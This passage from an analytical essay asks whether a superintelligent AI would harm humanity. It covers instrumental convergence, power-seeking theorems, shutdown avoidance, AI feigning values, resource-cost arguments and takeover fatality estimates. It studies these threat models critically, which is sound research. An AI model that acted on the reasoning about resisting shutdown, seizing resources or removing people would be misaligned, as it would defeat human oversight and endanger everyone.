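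| Inventions that might have seemed deadly | Chance of human extinction in 50 years | 3.9% |

The top three estimates all start from the same fossils. Freitas-Groff divides the human figure by the number of great ape or primate species because, as far as anyone knows, none of the others caused another species to die out. On this view, a clever new species usually changes little, and humans are the exception. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

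The comparison across 450 primate species is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence gap always brings control. But humans differ from other apes in having advanced tools, language and knowledge that builds up over generations, and a superintelligence would have all of these from the start. Its arrival would be much more like ours than like that of a new lemur species, so averaging over all primates understates the danger.

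The estimate for inventions depends even more on how one counts. No invention has ever wiped us out, so there is no observed rate to use. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption about an unknown rate, under which *n* harmless precedents imply a chance of

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

that the next one is fatal. Ten harmless precedents give 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, and ninety give about 0.5%. If we count nuclear weapons as one precedent we get a higher estimate than if we count each new type of bomb separately, although nothing about the world has changed.

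Putting the classes together in different ways, Freitas-Groff arrives at a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI drives humanity extinct by 2070. A range that wide rules out very little, and Freitas-Groff describes the whole exercise as rough. More useful is a contrast within it. The estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%, well above the estimates for extinction. In most of these comparisons the stronger party takes a great deal and the weaker one survives, which looks more like disempowerment than extinction. (An AI could also control resources for our benefit, so not all of that share counts as a loss.)

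Human societies fit awkwardly into this scheme. Freitas-Groff considered using the fate of indigenous peoples, and cites a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because much of this is absorption rather than extinction. But absorption is what matters for disempowerment, since a people can survive in large numbers and still lose its language, laws and land. Freitas-Groff does include governments and companies, on the grounds that an organisation of thousands can be more intelligent than any one person. Nearly everyone is a citizen of some state, and government spending in the United States equals about 44% of the economy, yet most people live under these far more powerful bodies without coming to much harm. This is less reassuring about AI because states and companies are made up of people and need taxpayers, staff and customers, while an AI with its own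 robots might not.

### Two ways to miscount

The overall share of species that have survived us can hide a much lower survival rate among those living where people want the land. Suppose a country has 1,000 species of insect. People leave 900 of them alone because they live on mountains and in marshes that nobody wants, and all 900 survive. The other 100 live in a fertile valley that people turn into farmland, and 60 of those die out. The overall survival rate is 94%, but for species in the valley it is only 40%. To know which figure applies to us, we have to know whether a superintelligence would want the places and materials we depend on. The high survival rate of ants therefore cannot show that indifference is safe for humans unless we assume that a superintelligence would not want them.

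Pessimists can make the reverse mistake by looking only at local destruction. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) describes people destroying ant colonies to build suburbs, and says a superintelligence could cause human extinction for the same reason. But builders destroy colonies without wiping out the species, so the example suggests human extinction only if a superintelligence's projects would cover everywhere people live.

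The other miscount comes from relying on survivors' accounts. If twenty small societies each met a much stronger one, and eight died out completely while twelve left descendants, a historian working from the descendants' accounts would find twelve encounters and twelve survivals. The historian might then conclude that meeting a stronger society is never fatal. One advantage of the megafauna figures over stories handed down is that they draw on fossils, which include species that left no descendants.

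The same bias affects what we can learn from our own past. If humanity had died out, no one would be alive to report it, so we were bound to find an unbroken record of survival whether the dangers had been large or small. A group can also have living descendants without having survived itself. Many people today carry some Neanderthal genes, but no Neanderthals are left.

### Where the comparison with ants fails

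Unlike ants, which did not build humans, we are building AI, and so have a chance to influence what it wants before it becomes powerful. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how much ants would have gained from the same chance. He answers with a series of imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow shaped to serve them. In one, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and are helpless when the colonies start dying. In another, they get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm them and release them beside the ants' nests for the pleasure of the rescue. The ants could not have ruled out anteater farms in advance, because they could not have conceived of them. Building AI therefore gives us a real advantage over the ants, but that advantage might shrink as the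 gap between AI and us widened.

Ants also cannot communicate with us about much. Conitzer imagines people managing to tell ants where to find food but failing to explain an infection. We might be just as lost if a superintelligence tried to explain its plans. Unlike ants, though, we could ask it not to destroy our home, and an AI that had learned human languages would understand the request. It might still have no reason to agree, and we might have nothing to offer it in return.

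Finally, ants cannot build a second humanity. If they could, and the new humans might side with them against us, we would watch anthills far more closely. A superintelligence would have that reason to watch us, since we might build a rival to it. The comparison with ants therefore makes the hopeful view look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the weaker party will always be harmless.

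## Why would a far superior AI harm people it does not compete with?

The standard case for fearing a superintelligence does not give it any quarrel with people. It runs as follows:

1. An AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, including goals that have nothing to do with people.
2. For most goals, it would do better if it had more resources and stayed in operation.
3. People live on land, energy and a climate that a superintelligence could put to other uses.
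4. So a superintelligence that did not care about people, and that nobody could stop, might kill them by taking or altering what they live on.

According to the comparable-power argument, a superintelligence's great strength keeps us safe from it, whereas according to the standard argument for existential risk, that strength makes it deadly.

### Different goals, similar means

The first step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, described earlier. Gallow (2023), in *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena. The thesis is about which AIs are possible, and some possible AIs are much more likely than others. A company that trains an AI to manage people's savings is more likely to get one that wants something to do with money than one that wants to dance.

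The second step relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The digits never run out, so it can always use more computers, and more metal and electricity to make and run them. People have a lot of metal, and they might also switch the AI off, which would stop the calculation. Bostrom concludes that in many situations this AI would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats. Yudkowsky has made the same point, writing that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" even if the AI neither hates nor loves you.

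A far superior AI would still have a use for nearby resources after it found richer ones, just as people kept cutting down forests after they had coal. It would leave our copper in the ground only if mining it took more effort than the copper was worth, or if the AI had some other reason to leave it there.

Writers on AI safety still build on instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, cites it as a reason capable systems might resist shutdown, deceive people and gather resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also starts from it, but acknowledges that some philosophers think it is weaker than claimed.

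### One outcome or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an AI comes to a fork. If it goes left, it gets outcome A. If it goes right, it can choose between B, C and D. We don't know its goal, so we draw the value it places on each outcome at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite, and three of the four are on the right, so an AI that always takes the route to its favourite will go right three times in four.

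The same pattern appears if we start from a particular goal and rearrange its values. The values 10, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six put the 10 on A, and the other 18 put it on one of the three outcomes on the right. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the options behind one choice include a copy of the options behind another, then at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by saying that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

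They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state *s*,

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it plans perfectly. The average is over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values at our fork are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side of the fork has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right side has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

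Being switched off resembles outcome A, because nothing else can follow it. Suppose staying on keeps 99 final outcomes within reach and shutdown is the hundredth. If each outcome is given a random value, shutdown will be the best only one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues describe a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means death and any other direction leaves thousands of possible futures. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run will usually avoid dying there, even though most of the goals counted are nothing like the game's scoring system.

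### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes an idealised agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent knows which state it is in and follows the best possible plan for its goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide some information, and that even superhuman trained systems rarely find the best plan, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. The count also gives every rearrangement of a goal the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that engineers do not choose goals at random, but add that a goal free of bad incentives may be hard to specify.

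A more serious gap for our purposes is that the theorem does not model people. At the fork, the AI would go right three times in four whether the outcomes on that side were all harmless to humans or all deadly. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

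Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a further objection with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can move around in but never leave. In one state it counts one sheep, in another two, and so on. At our fork, this would mean replacing A with ten ways of counting sheep. The best of the 13 outcomes would then be on the left ten times in 13, and by the logic of the theorem most AIs would choose to count sheep. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it seems absurd, because any sensible AI would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states behind a choice is not a good guide to what an AI would do.

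The second answer seems better, and Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy for it. It limits the theorem without making it worthless. An AI does have more options if it stays on than if it is switched off, but the precise odds depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes, just as the estimate for deadly inventions in the previous section depended on whether each new bomb counted separately.

### Reasons to leave power alone

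An agent may have a use for something and still not pursue it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to get it, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad also has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He therefore separates three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence is for the first.

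Much depends on what else the AI cares about. Thorstad notes that an AI that thought slightly too highly of green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten anyone's life. A dangerous AI would value human survival so little that its other aims easily outweighed it. Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an AI. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours in order to test treatments. It answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives. This is evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by such a request, whereas some older stories about runaway AI depend on a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally. The answer is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because an AI could understand our wishes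 without sharing them, according to the orthogonality thesis.

An AI's willingness to take resources from people also depends on the drawbacks of doing so, and these change as the gap between AI and people widens. Gallow considers the reply that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources and would therefore be more willing to do it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that an AI would face few of them without knowing its desires. That is fair for some drawbacks, since an AI might dislike digging up cities. But others depend mostly on ability. While the pi-calculating AI is fighting over a power station, it isn't calculating, and it may lose the fight. A far superior AI would win sooner and more reliably, so it would lose less of almost anything it might want.

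### How strong is the convergence?

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assigning random desires to an imaginary superintelligence called Sia and working out what she would choose. For any two complete plans with different expected results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. She still goes right three times in four at our fork, because three of the four complete plans begin by going right and each plan is equally likely to be her favourite. Gallow accepts that Sia would lean towards choices that lead to further choices. For example, if she is offered a prize each day for 30 days and can take just one, she will take the first only one time in 30.

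But an AI that prefers to have more choices may not always protect itself, even though being switched off would remove its options. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but lets her choose again if she lives. If her desires are random, she will probably play roulette, because more of her possible plans begin with that choice.

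Sia also leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that going right at our fork only enters her in a lottery for B, C or D. She then compares A with the average of the other three, and she is as likely to go left as right. But when she has several acts to choose from, the more uncertain ones are at a disadvantage, because an average of many random values is rarely the highest value on a list. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, she picks the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

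Gallow uses this finding to argue that Sia might avoid trying to eliminate humanity, since the result would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict. But the further ahead an AI is, the less our response affects the result. On this point, Gallow's reasoning is therefore much less reassuring about a superintelligence than about an AI of roughly human power, even though the comparable-power argument concludes that only the latter is dangerous.

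One reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of these decisions involves gathering resources now to use later. The reader proposed a world of a million time steps, described by 1,000 numbers, in which technology and resources increase what an agent can change. The reader thought most random goals in such a world would favour gaining control early. Gallow replied that more plans would begin with gaining control, but those plans would also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. The reader did not run the model, so the question remains open. It is still the right kind of case to study, because a real AI would have a long future in which to use whatever it acquired early on.

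All these results also depend on desires being random, which Gallow assumes for the sake of argument and Thorstad disputes. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. We can describe values that reverse those preferences, but that doesn't mean he came close to having them. If training steers an AI's values even moderately well, the proportion of possible goals that are dangerous is a poor estimate of the chance that the AI will have a dangerous one.

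Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning human values to learning faces. A person who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, but AI trained on photographs almost never does. If AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, it would not leave out anything important. Grace also mentions the main reason for doubt, which is that training might produce an AI that only pretended to have the values its makers wanted. That would be harder to spot than a missing nose.

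### Would an AI keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that giving up a goal does not in itself make an agent neglect the means to any goal it has at the time. Suppose an agent wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and gives up the goal after the first. It paints while it wants a blue wall, and by the second day it no longer wants one, so it isn't neglecting anything it wants when it stops.

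A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples to an agent that wants a blue wall. The critic thinks the agent is irrational when it decides to abandon this goal, because it still wants a blue wall and knowingly does something that will prevent there being one. Another critic put the disagreement in terms of how an agent judges the future. Let *V*₀ be the agent's goal today and *V*ₜ whatever goal it has on day *t*. An agent that tries to maximize the total of *V*₀ over all future days will protect *V*₀. If it instead tries to maximize the total of *V*ₜ, judging each day by the goal it has that day, it has no such reason to protect *V*₀, but it has a strange incentive to rewrite itself at once with a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

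The critics seem right about agents that plan ahead using their current goal, which are the agents most people in this debate worry about. Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list but considers preserving desires the most plausible item on it. Southan claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from dropping its goals, which is a narrower position than the paper's title might suggest. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will drop theirs.

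Even if Southan and colleagues are right, a superintelligence could still be dangerous. An AI that gave up one goal would presumably act on another, which might leave people out just as completely, and it would still have a use for electricity. Indifference to changes in its goals would mainly give an AI one less reason to fear the people who might change them. That would matter more while the AI and people had comparable power, when people might be able to change its goals, than after the AI became far superior.

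### Weak, modest and short-term goals

Grace questions whether AI would have the sort of goals that make everything in the universe look useful. An agent that always did whatever best served a single measure of value would have a reason to control anything that affected that measure. But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so every real agent falls short of this ideal. Grace imagines a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a system that also opens and closes the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at exactly the right temperature. An AI nearer the middle might work hard to make Walmart profitable, with plans and forecasts, without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

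Businesses might want this milder kind of AI, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. An AI with inconsistent preferences also might not make itself more single-minded. Grace gives the example of an agent with circular preferences among fruits, which corrects one inconsistency and ends up with a ranking just as circular.

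This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would pursue one aim with perfect consistency, but it may not need perfect consistency to endanger us. Grace admits that humans, who fall well short of it, already seem close enough to be alarming. People hunted the giant sloths without having a single measure of value.

An AI's goal can also be easy to satisfy. If it wants a fixed amount of something and already has it, more resources are of little use to it. A goal can also be short-term. Grace points out that somebody who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time getting rich to invest in better chess. Since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, she sees limited demand for AI that does. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and taking over the world first would delay the delivery.

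Limits on an AI's goal work best when they cover both the amount it calls for and its duration. An AI that must keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees for ever needs very little power, but it has a reason to care who controls the electricity supply in a thousand years. An AI that wants as many tomatoes as possible by Friday could always use more resources, but it has almost no time to acquire them. An AI that wants one warm greenhouse until Friday seems safe on both counts.

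However, the world may contain many superintelligent systems, and their goals need not all be modest. If 999 of them want one greenhouse each and the last wants as many greenhouses as possible, the last will try to gather far more than the rest. The others might stop it, but only if they noticed in time and cared about the result. Grace was also writing in 2022, when the best-known systems answered questions or drew pictures on request. Developers have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks without supervision. Even a task of several weeks is short compared with the greenhouse example, but development is not heading in the direction her more hopeful scenarios describe.

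### From power to extinction

The standard case is that a superintelligence would seek power, that it would take what people need, and that everyone would die. Each of the last two conclusions depends on the one before it and also needs premises of its own.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What the comparable-power argument denies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI seeks power | Goals that reach well into the future and that more power would serve, at an acceptable cost | Nothing, so long as the AI seeks its power elsewhere |
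| It takes what people need | Our land, energy or materials are still worth taking, and the AI gives our welfare too little weight to leave them | That a far superior AI would want what we live on |
| Everyone dies | The taking or its side effects reach everywhere, people cannot stop or adapt to them, and nobody keeps a remnant alive | That people would be in its way, or at least that the harm would reach all of them |

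The theorem of Turner and colleagues supports the first row, with the limits already described, but not the other two. Gallow adds that an AI's power need not come at humanity's expense. What counts as power depends on an agent's ends, and an AI might gain much of what it needs without our losing anything we need. But an AI that gained control over decisions about our future would have disempowered us even if it left our farms alone.

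*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the second and third rows with a story in which almost nobody sets out to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and humans become a small minority of customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels proves more profitable than growing food in one region after another. Pollution that poisons people but does not harm machines increases in some places. People protest, but they no longer have the votes or money to change anything, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans are dead, mainly from hunger.

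In this story, the machines only have to value farmland slightly more than the people who live on it can pay. For humanity to come near extinction, this would have to happen almost everywhere, because people would survive in a few farming valleys that nobody wanted to convert or that a law protected. The story also depends on people having already lost political power, so it describes disempowerment first and extinction later.

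Machines that take our farmland are competing with us in one sense, since both sides want the same ground. But this competition would not end once the machines were strong enough, because our resistance was never their reason for taking the land. Calling it competition does not help a defender of the comparable-power argument, according to which a superintelligence would not want the land in the first place.

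A person can be almost sure that a misaligned superintelligence would seek power and still doubt that it would kill everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that you put the chance that it seeks power at 90%, the chance that it then takes what people need at 50%, and the chance that this kills everyone at one in three. Your overall chance of extinction by this route would be 15%. The comparable-power argument could therefore be right even if the whole theory of instrumental convergence is true, provided that a superintelligence found nothing worth taking among the things that keep us alive.

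## What would a superintelligence gain by removing humanity?

An AI deciding whether to fight us would weigh what we occupy and use (*V*), plus the damage it expects us to do (*D*), against what it would lose by fighting (*F*). The rough estimates that exist for some of these quantities are very small, because everything humanity lives on is a tiny fraction of what a superintelligence could eventually reach. People who agree on the size of that fraction still disagree about whether its smallness would protect us.

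### The Earth's share of the Sun

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is our distance from the Sun. The Earth therefore intercepts

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

of the Sun's output. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

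In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky answers "effective accelerationists", enthusiasts for rapid AI development who argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that built a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun to capture its energy, could leave a gap for the Earth by giving up 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, would be $77. Without the gap, the Earth would get only infrared heat from the shell, and crops can't grow on that.

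Keeping people alive takes much less energy than lighting a planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. (That counts only the energy our bodies use. Growing food takes far more light, since plants waste most of what they receive.)

An AI might want matter more than light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy in its mass. The Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, but that is more than 6,000 times its share of sunlight. An AI that took the Sun apart for its matter would leave us in the dark, even if it never touched the Earth. Sparing the Sun would mean giving up nearly all the matter nearby, whereas keeping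 people in shelters with artificial light would take very few resources.

The resources an AI would need to spare humanity therefore depend on what counts as sparing it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks that preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use about a trillionth. Most people who hope that a superintelligence will leave us alone have in mind preserving the Earth, the option that uses the most resources.

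### The cost of delay

The Earth's tiny share of the total understates its value to a young superintelligence, which at first has almost nothing else. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Soares explains why an AI with no concern for people might use the planet up. Living things store energy, and by his estimate, which he says he was recalling from years before, burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. Even an AI that also used the Sun would gain by burning the biosphere, provided it got more energy out than extracting it used.

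An AI would gain more from being free to build as fast as possible than from collecting ten days' worth of sunlight once. Factories that kept doubling would soon give off enough heat and pollution to wreck the climate. In a comment under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers this more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

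A month's delay has a price because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are passing permanently out of reach. Suppose, as a round figure, that the resources an AI could ever reach shrink by one part in five billion each year. A month's delay then costs it

1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000,

or one part in 60 billion. This fits Greenblatt's judgement that the delay would cost well under a billionth.

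The calculation assumes that the AI is patient. If the value it placed on a future reward halved with each year of waiting, a month's delay would make it lose nearly 6% of that value, more than three billion times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a distant reward and more reason to accept a deal that people offer it now.

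These figures suggest a better argument for the comparable-power side than the claim that a superintelligence would not want our resources. The more resources an AI has, the smaller the share it must give up to spare us. An AI that owned ten power stations might have to forgo much of its income to leave ours alone, while an AI with a galaxy would hardly notice the loss, even if it had a use for the Earth. But it would still need some reason to spare us, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it would have one.

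### Would an AI pay even a tiny cost?

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People readily spend more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as ours are, and thinks they could easily include a slight concern for the civilisation that built it. Because the AI would have so little at stake, that concern would be enough to make it spare us, though a slight dislike would also be enough to make it kill us.

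Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would have to give up to spare people, and *k* the largest share it would be willing to give up for them. People are safe from this danger if

*k* > *c*.

Christiano estimates that humans, taken together, would devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. If an AI were equally kind, and *c*, the share of its resources needed to spare humanity, were a billionth, it would be willing to give up a thousand times that share.

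Yudkowsky replies to the accelerationists that an agent does not give up even a tiny fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit "if he wanted to", and in MIRI's essay Yudkowsky says that whether he would buy it depends almost entirely on that condition and very little on the size of his fortune. In terms of the inequality, a small *c* does not help if *k* is zero.

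Several people in the LessWrong discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* complained that the essay attacks a weak argument and ignores Christiano's. They have a point, but Christiano's and Yudkowsky's claims are compatible. Christiano also needs *k* to be above zero, and Yudkowsky grants that an AI that wanted us alive could easily keep us alive. The two disagree about how likely a misaligned AI is to care about us at all, which nobody has a way to measure. Christiano could see putting the chance at 50%, but not at 10%. Greenblatt suggests that the chance of at least a small motive to keep us alive is perhaps 85%, while one reader of his notes could not honestly go above 10% or 15%.

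The comparison with Arnault can also count in our favour. One commenter estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others was right. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault chooses his own causes. Even if he gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and your request would probably not be among them. But humanity would stand out from other possible causes, because we would already exist, would have built the AI, and would be asking only to keep what we had. A commenter replied that each earlier generation of AI could make a similar plea, and that people did not reserve Africa for the wild primates. Still, people have spent far more than a trillionth of their wealth on protecting chimpanzees.

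Soares's main objection is that an AI could act on its concern for us in many ways other than giving us what we want. He accepts that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, in just the right way, might well give us an enjoyable future. But an AI that was fond of people might instead replace us with something it liked better, and Soares does not count that as survival. In the same way, people who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so redesign the animals. He thinks getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely.

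This is a serious objection to Christiano's numbers, because *k* has to measure concern of the right kind. It seems less convincing as a reason to expect that we would die, because an AI's concern for us could be distorted in many ways, some of which would leave people alive in conditions they hated. One participant in the discussion complained that people who talk about AI keeping us alive seldom mention outcomes worse than death.

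An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. Christiano and Greenblatt both take seriously the idea that aliens, or other civilisations whose wishes the AI could only guess at, might value our survival enough to make it worth devoting a trillionth of the AI's resources to keeping us alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of our brains and sell them to aliens, which would preserve people in some form but would not leave humanity alone.

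A powerful AI also might not chase such small gains. Yudkowsky's example is the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn even when it is winning easily. A commenter replied that the Go program AlphaGo often gave points away near the end of a game it was sure to win, letting a lead of one and a half or two and a half points shrink to half a point. Its designers had built it to win by any margin. An AI like that would not kill anyone to gain a billionth, but it would not take any trouble to save anyone for that gain either.

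### The cost of removing people

A powerful AI may gain very little from removing people, but it might also find removing them very easy. A critic in the same discussion observed that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained. In the same way, a superintelligence should spare us if killing us would use up a billionth of its resources and gain it only a trillionth. The drawbacks would include any resistance and the distrust of other AIs that might wonder whether they were next.

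Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before they knew they were under attack, and lose practically nothing in doing so. The critic expected people to anticipate such weapons and to have defences by then. If the critic is right, even a more advanced AI would still lose something in a fight, because human technology improves too. But that would help only while our defences kept pace, and a superintelligence is by definition much better than we are at inventing things.

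These two numbers are so small that changing the estimated delay by a few days, or adding a slight risk that someone would retaliate, is enough to reverse the answer. A superintelligence is likely to go out of its way to kill us only if it has a stronger motive than taking our land and sunlight, and there are at least two candidates.

### The threat of a second superintelligence

People too weak to defeat a superintelligence might still build a second one that could challenge it. Soares expects an AI to find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it builds from whatever superintelligence they produce next. He also thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt, since they would be trying to hide.

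The AI could have this motive without wanting anything we have. The danger people pose to it, *D*, could be large even after we had lost any ability to harm it directly, because we might still be able to bring in something else that could.

But an AI may have less drastic ways to keep people away from computers than killing everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano in the discussion under Soares's post, argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person. Running them would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have less than one chance in a billion of serious trouble from people. Another commenter suggested that an AI could destroy our technology, since eight billion people without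 it would not build a superintelligence any time soon, but recognised that most of them would starve without modern supply chains.

How long the threat would last depends on how quickly the first superintelligence keeps improving. Suppose that people secretly launch a second one a year after the first, and that both double their power every month. As long as the doubling continues, the second will be 12 doublings behind, with 1/4,096 of the first one's power, and will pose little threat to it. Now suppose that each one's growth levels off after two years, as it nears the limits of what is possible. The second will then catch up, and the first would have been better off preventing the launch.

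An AI's motive to kill us because we might build a rival is therefore strongest when the AI is ahead but a rival could still catch up. That gives some support to the comparable-power argument, but the relevant gap is between the first superintelligence and the next one. Both could be far more powerful than we are, so people might remain a threat worth removing long after AI had surpassed them.

### Races between AIs

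A superintelligence's peers would be other superintelligences. Christiano considers conflict among them the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If every AI moved a few days faster, they would gain hardly anything as a group, but an AI that moved a few days faster than the others could end up with a much larger share.

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each doubles what it has every month. If one pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable, it will have half as much as its rival from then on, so it will hold a third of the total instead of a half. It has given up a third of its share, whereas a lone AI would lose only one part in 60 billion by pausing for a month. It would have to care about us a great deal to do this willingly, and if it did, its more ruthless rival could destroy it and then humanity.

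The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down. Greenblatt therefore limits the danger to cases where the AIs are locked in a huge industrial race, they fail to coordinate, and sparing people would take a substantial fraction of what each of them has. Superintelligences might be very good at making agreements, but one commenter pointed out that they could divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which kept fighting one another without giving up their conquests.

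Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. If so, the competition would end before it changed the climate much, and the winning AI could take its time. Whether one AI could gain such a lead depends on the speed of takeoff.

A race between superintelligences would confirm part of the comparable-power argument, since the rivals would be equals who want the same things. But people would be living in the middle of the conflict, and our weakness would not protect us. Each side would be rushing out of fear of the other, and could harm us without having any quarrel with us.

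### Estimates of how many would die

If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt expects that about half of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. By a takeover he means that misaligned AIs which no group of people controls have seized effectively all power, and did not get it through deals with humans that they largely kept. He counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else. He describes his notes on the question as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

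| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | A 10% chance that a large share of people die but some survive | 15% |
| AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | An 8% chance of many deaths, which seems to include extinction | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

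The industrial figures come from the argument about small costs. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive is not enough at 20%. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient. He then improves our chances a little, because the AIs might care about us a great deal or might not want to expand quickly. For the overall death toll, he combines the 25% chance of extinction with an average loss of 35% of people in the other cases:

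0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

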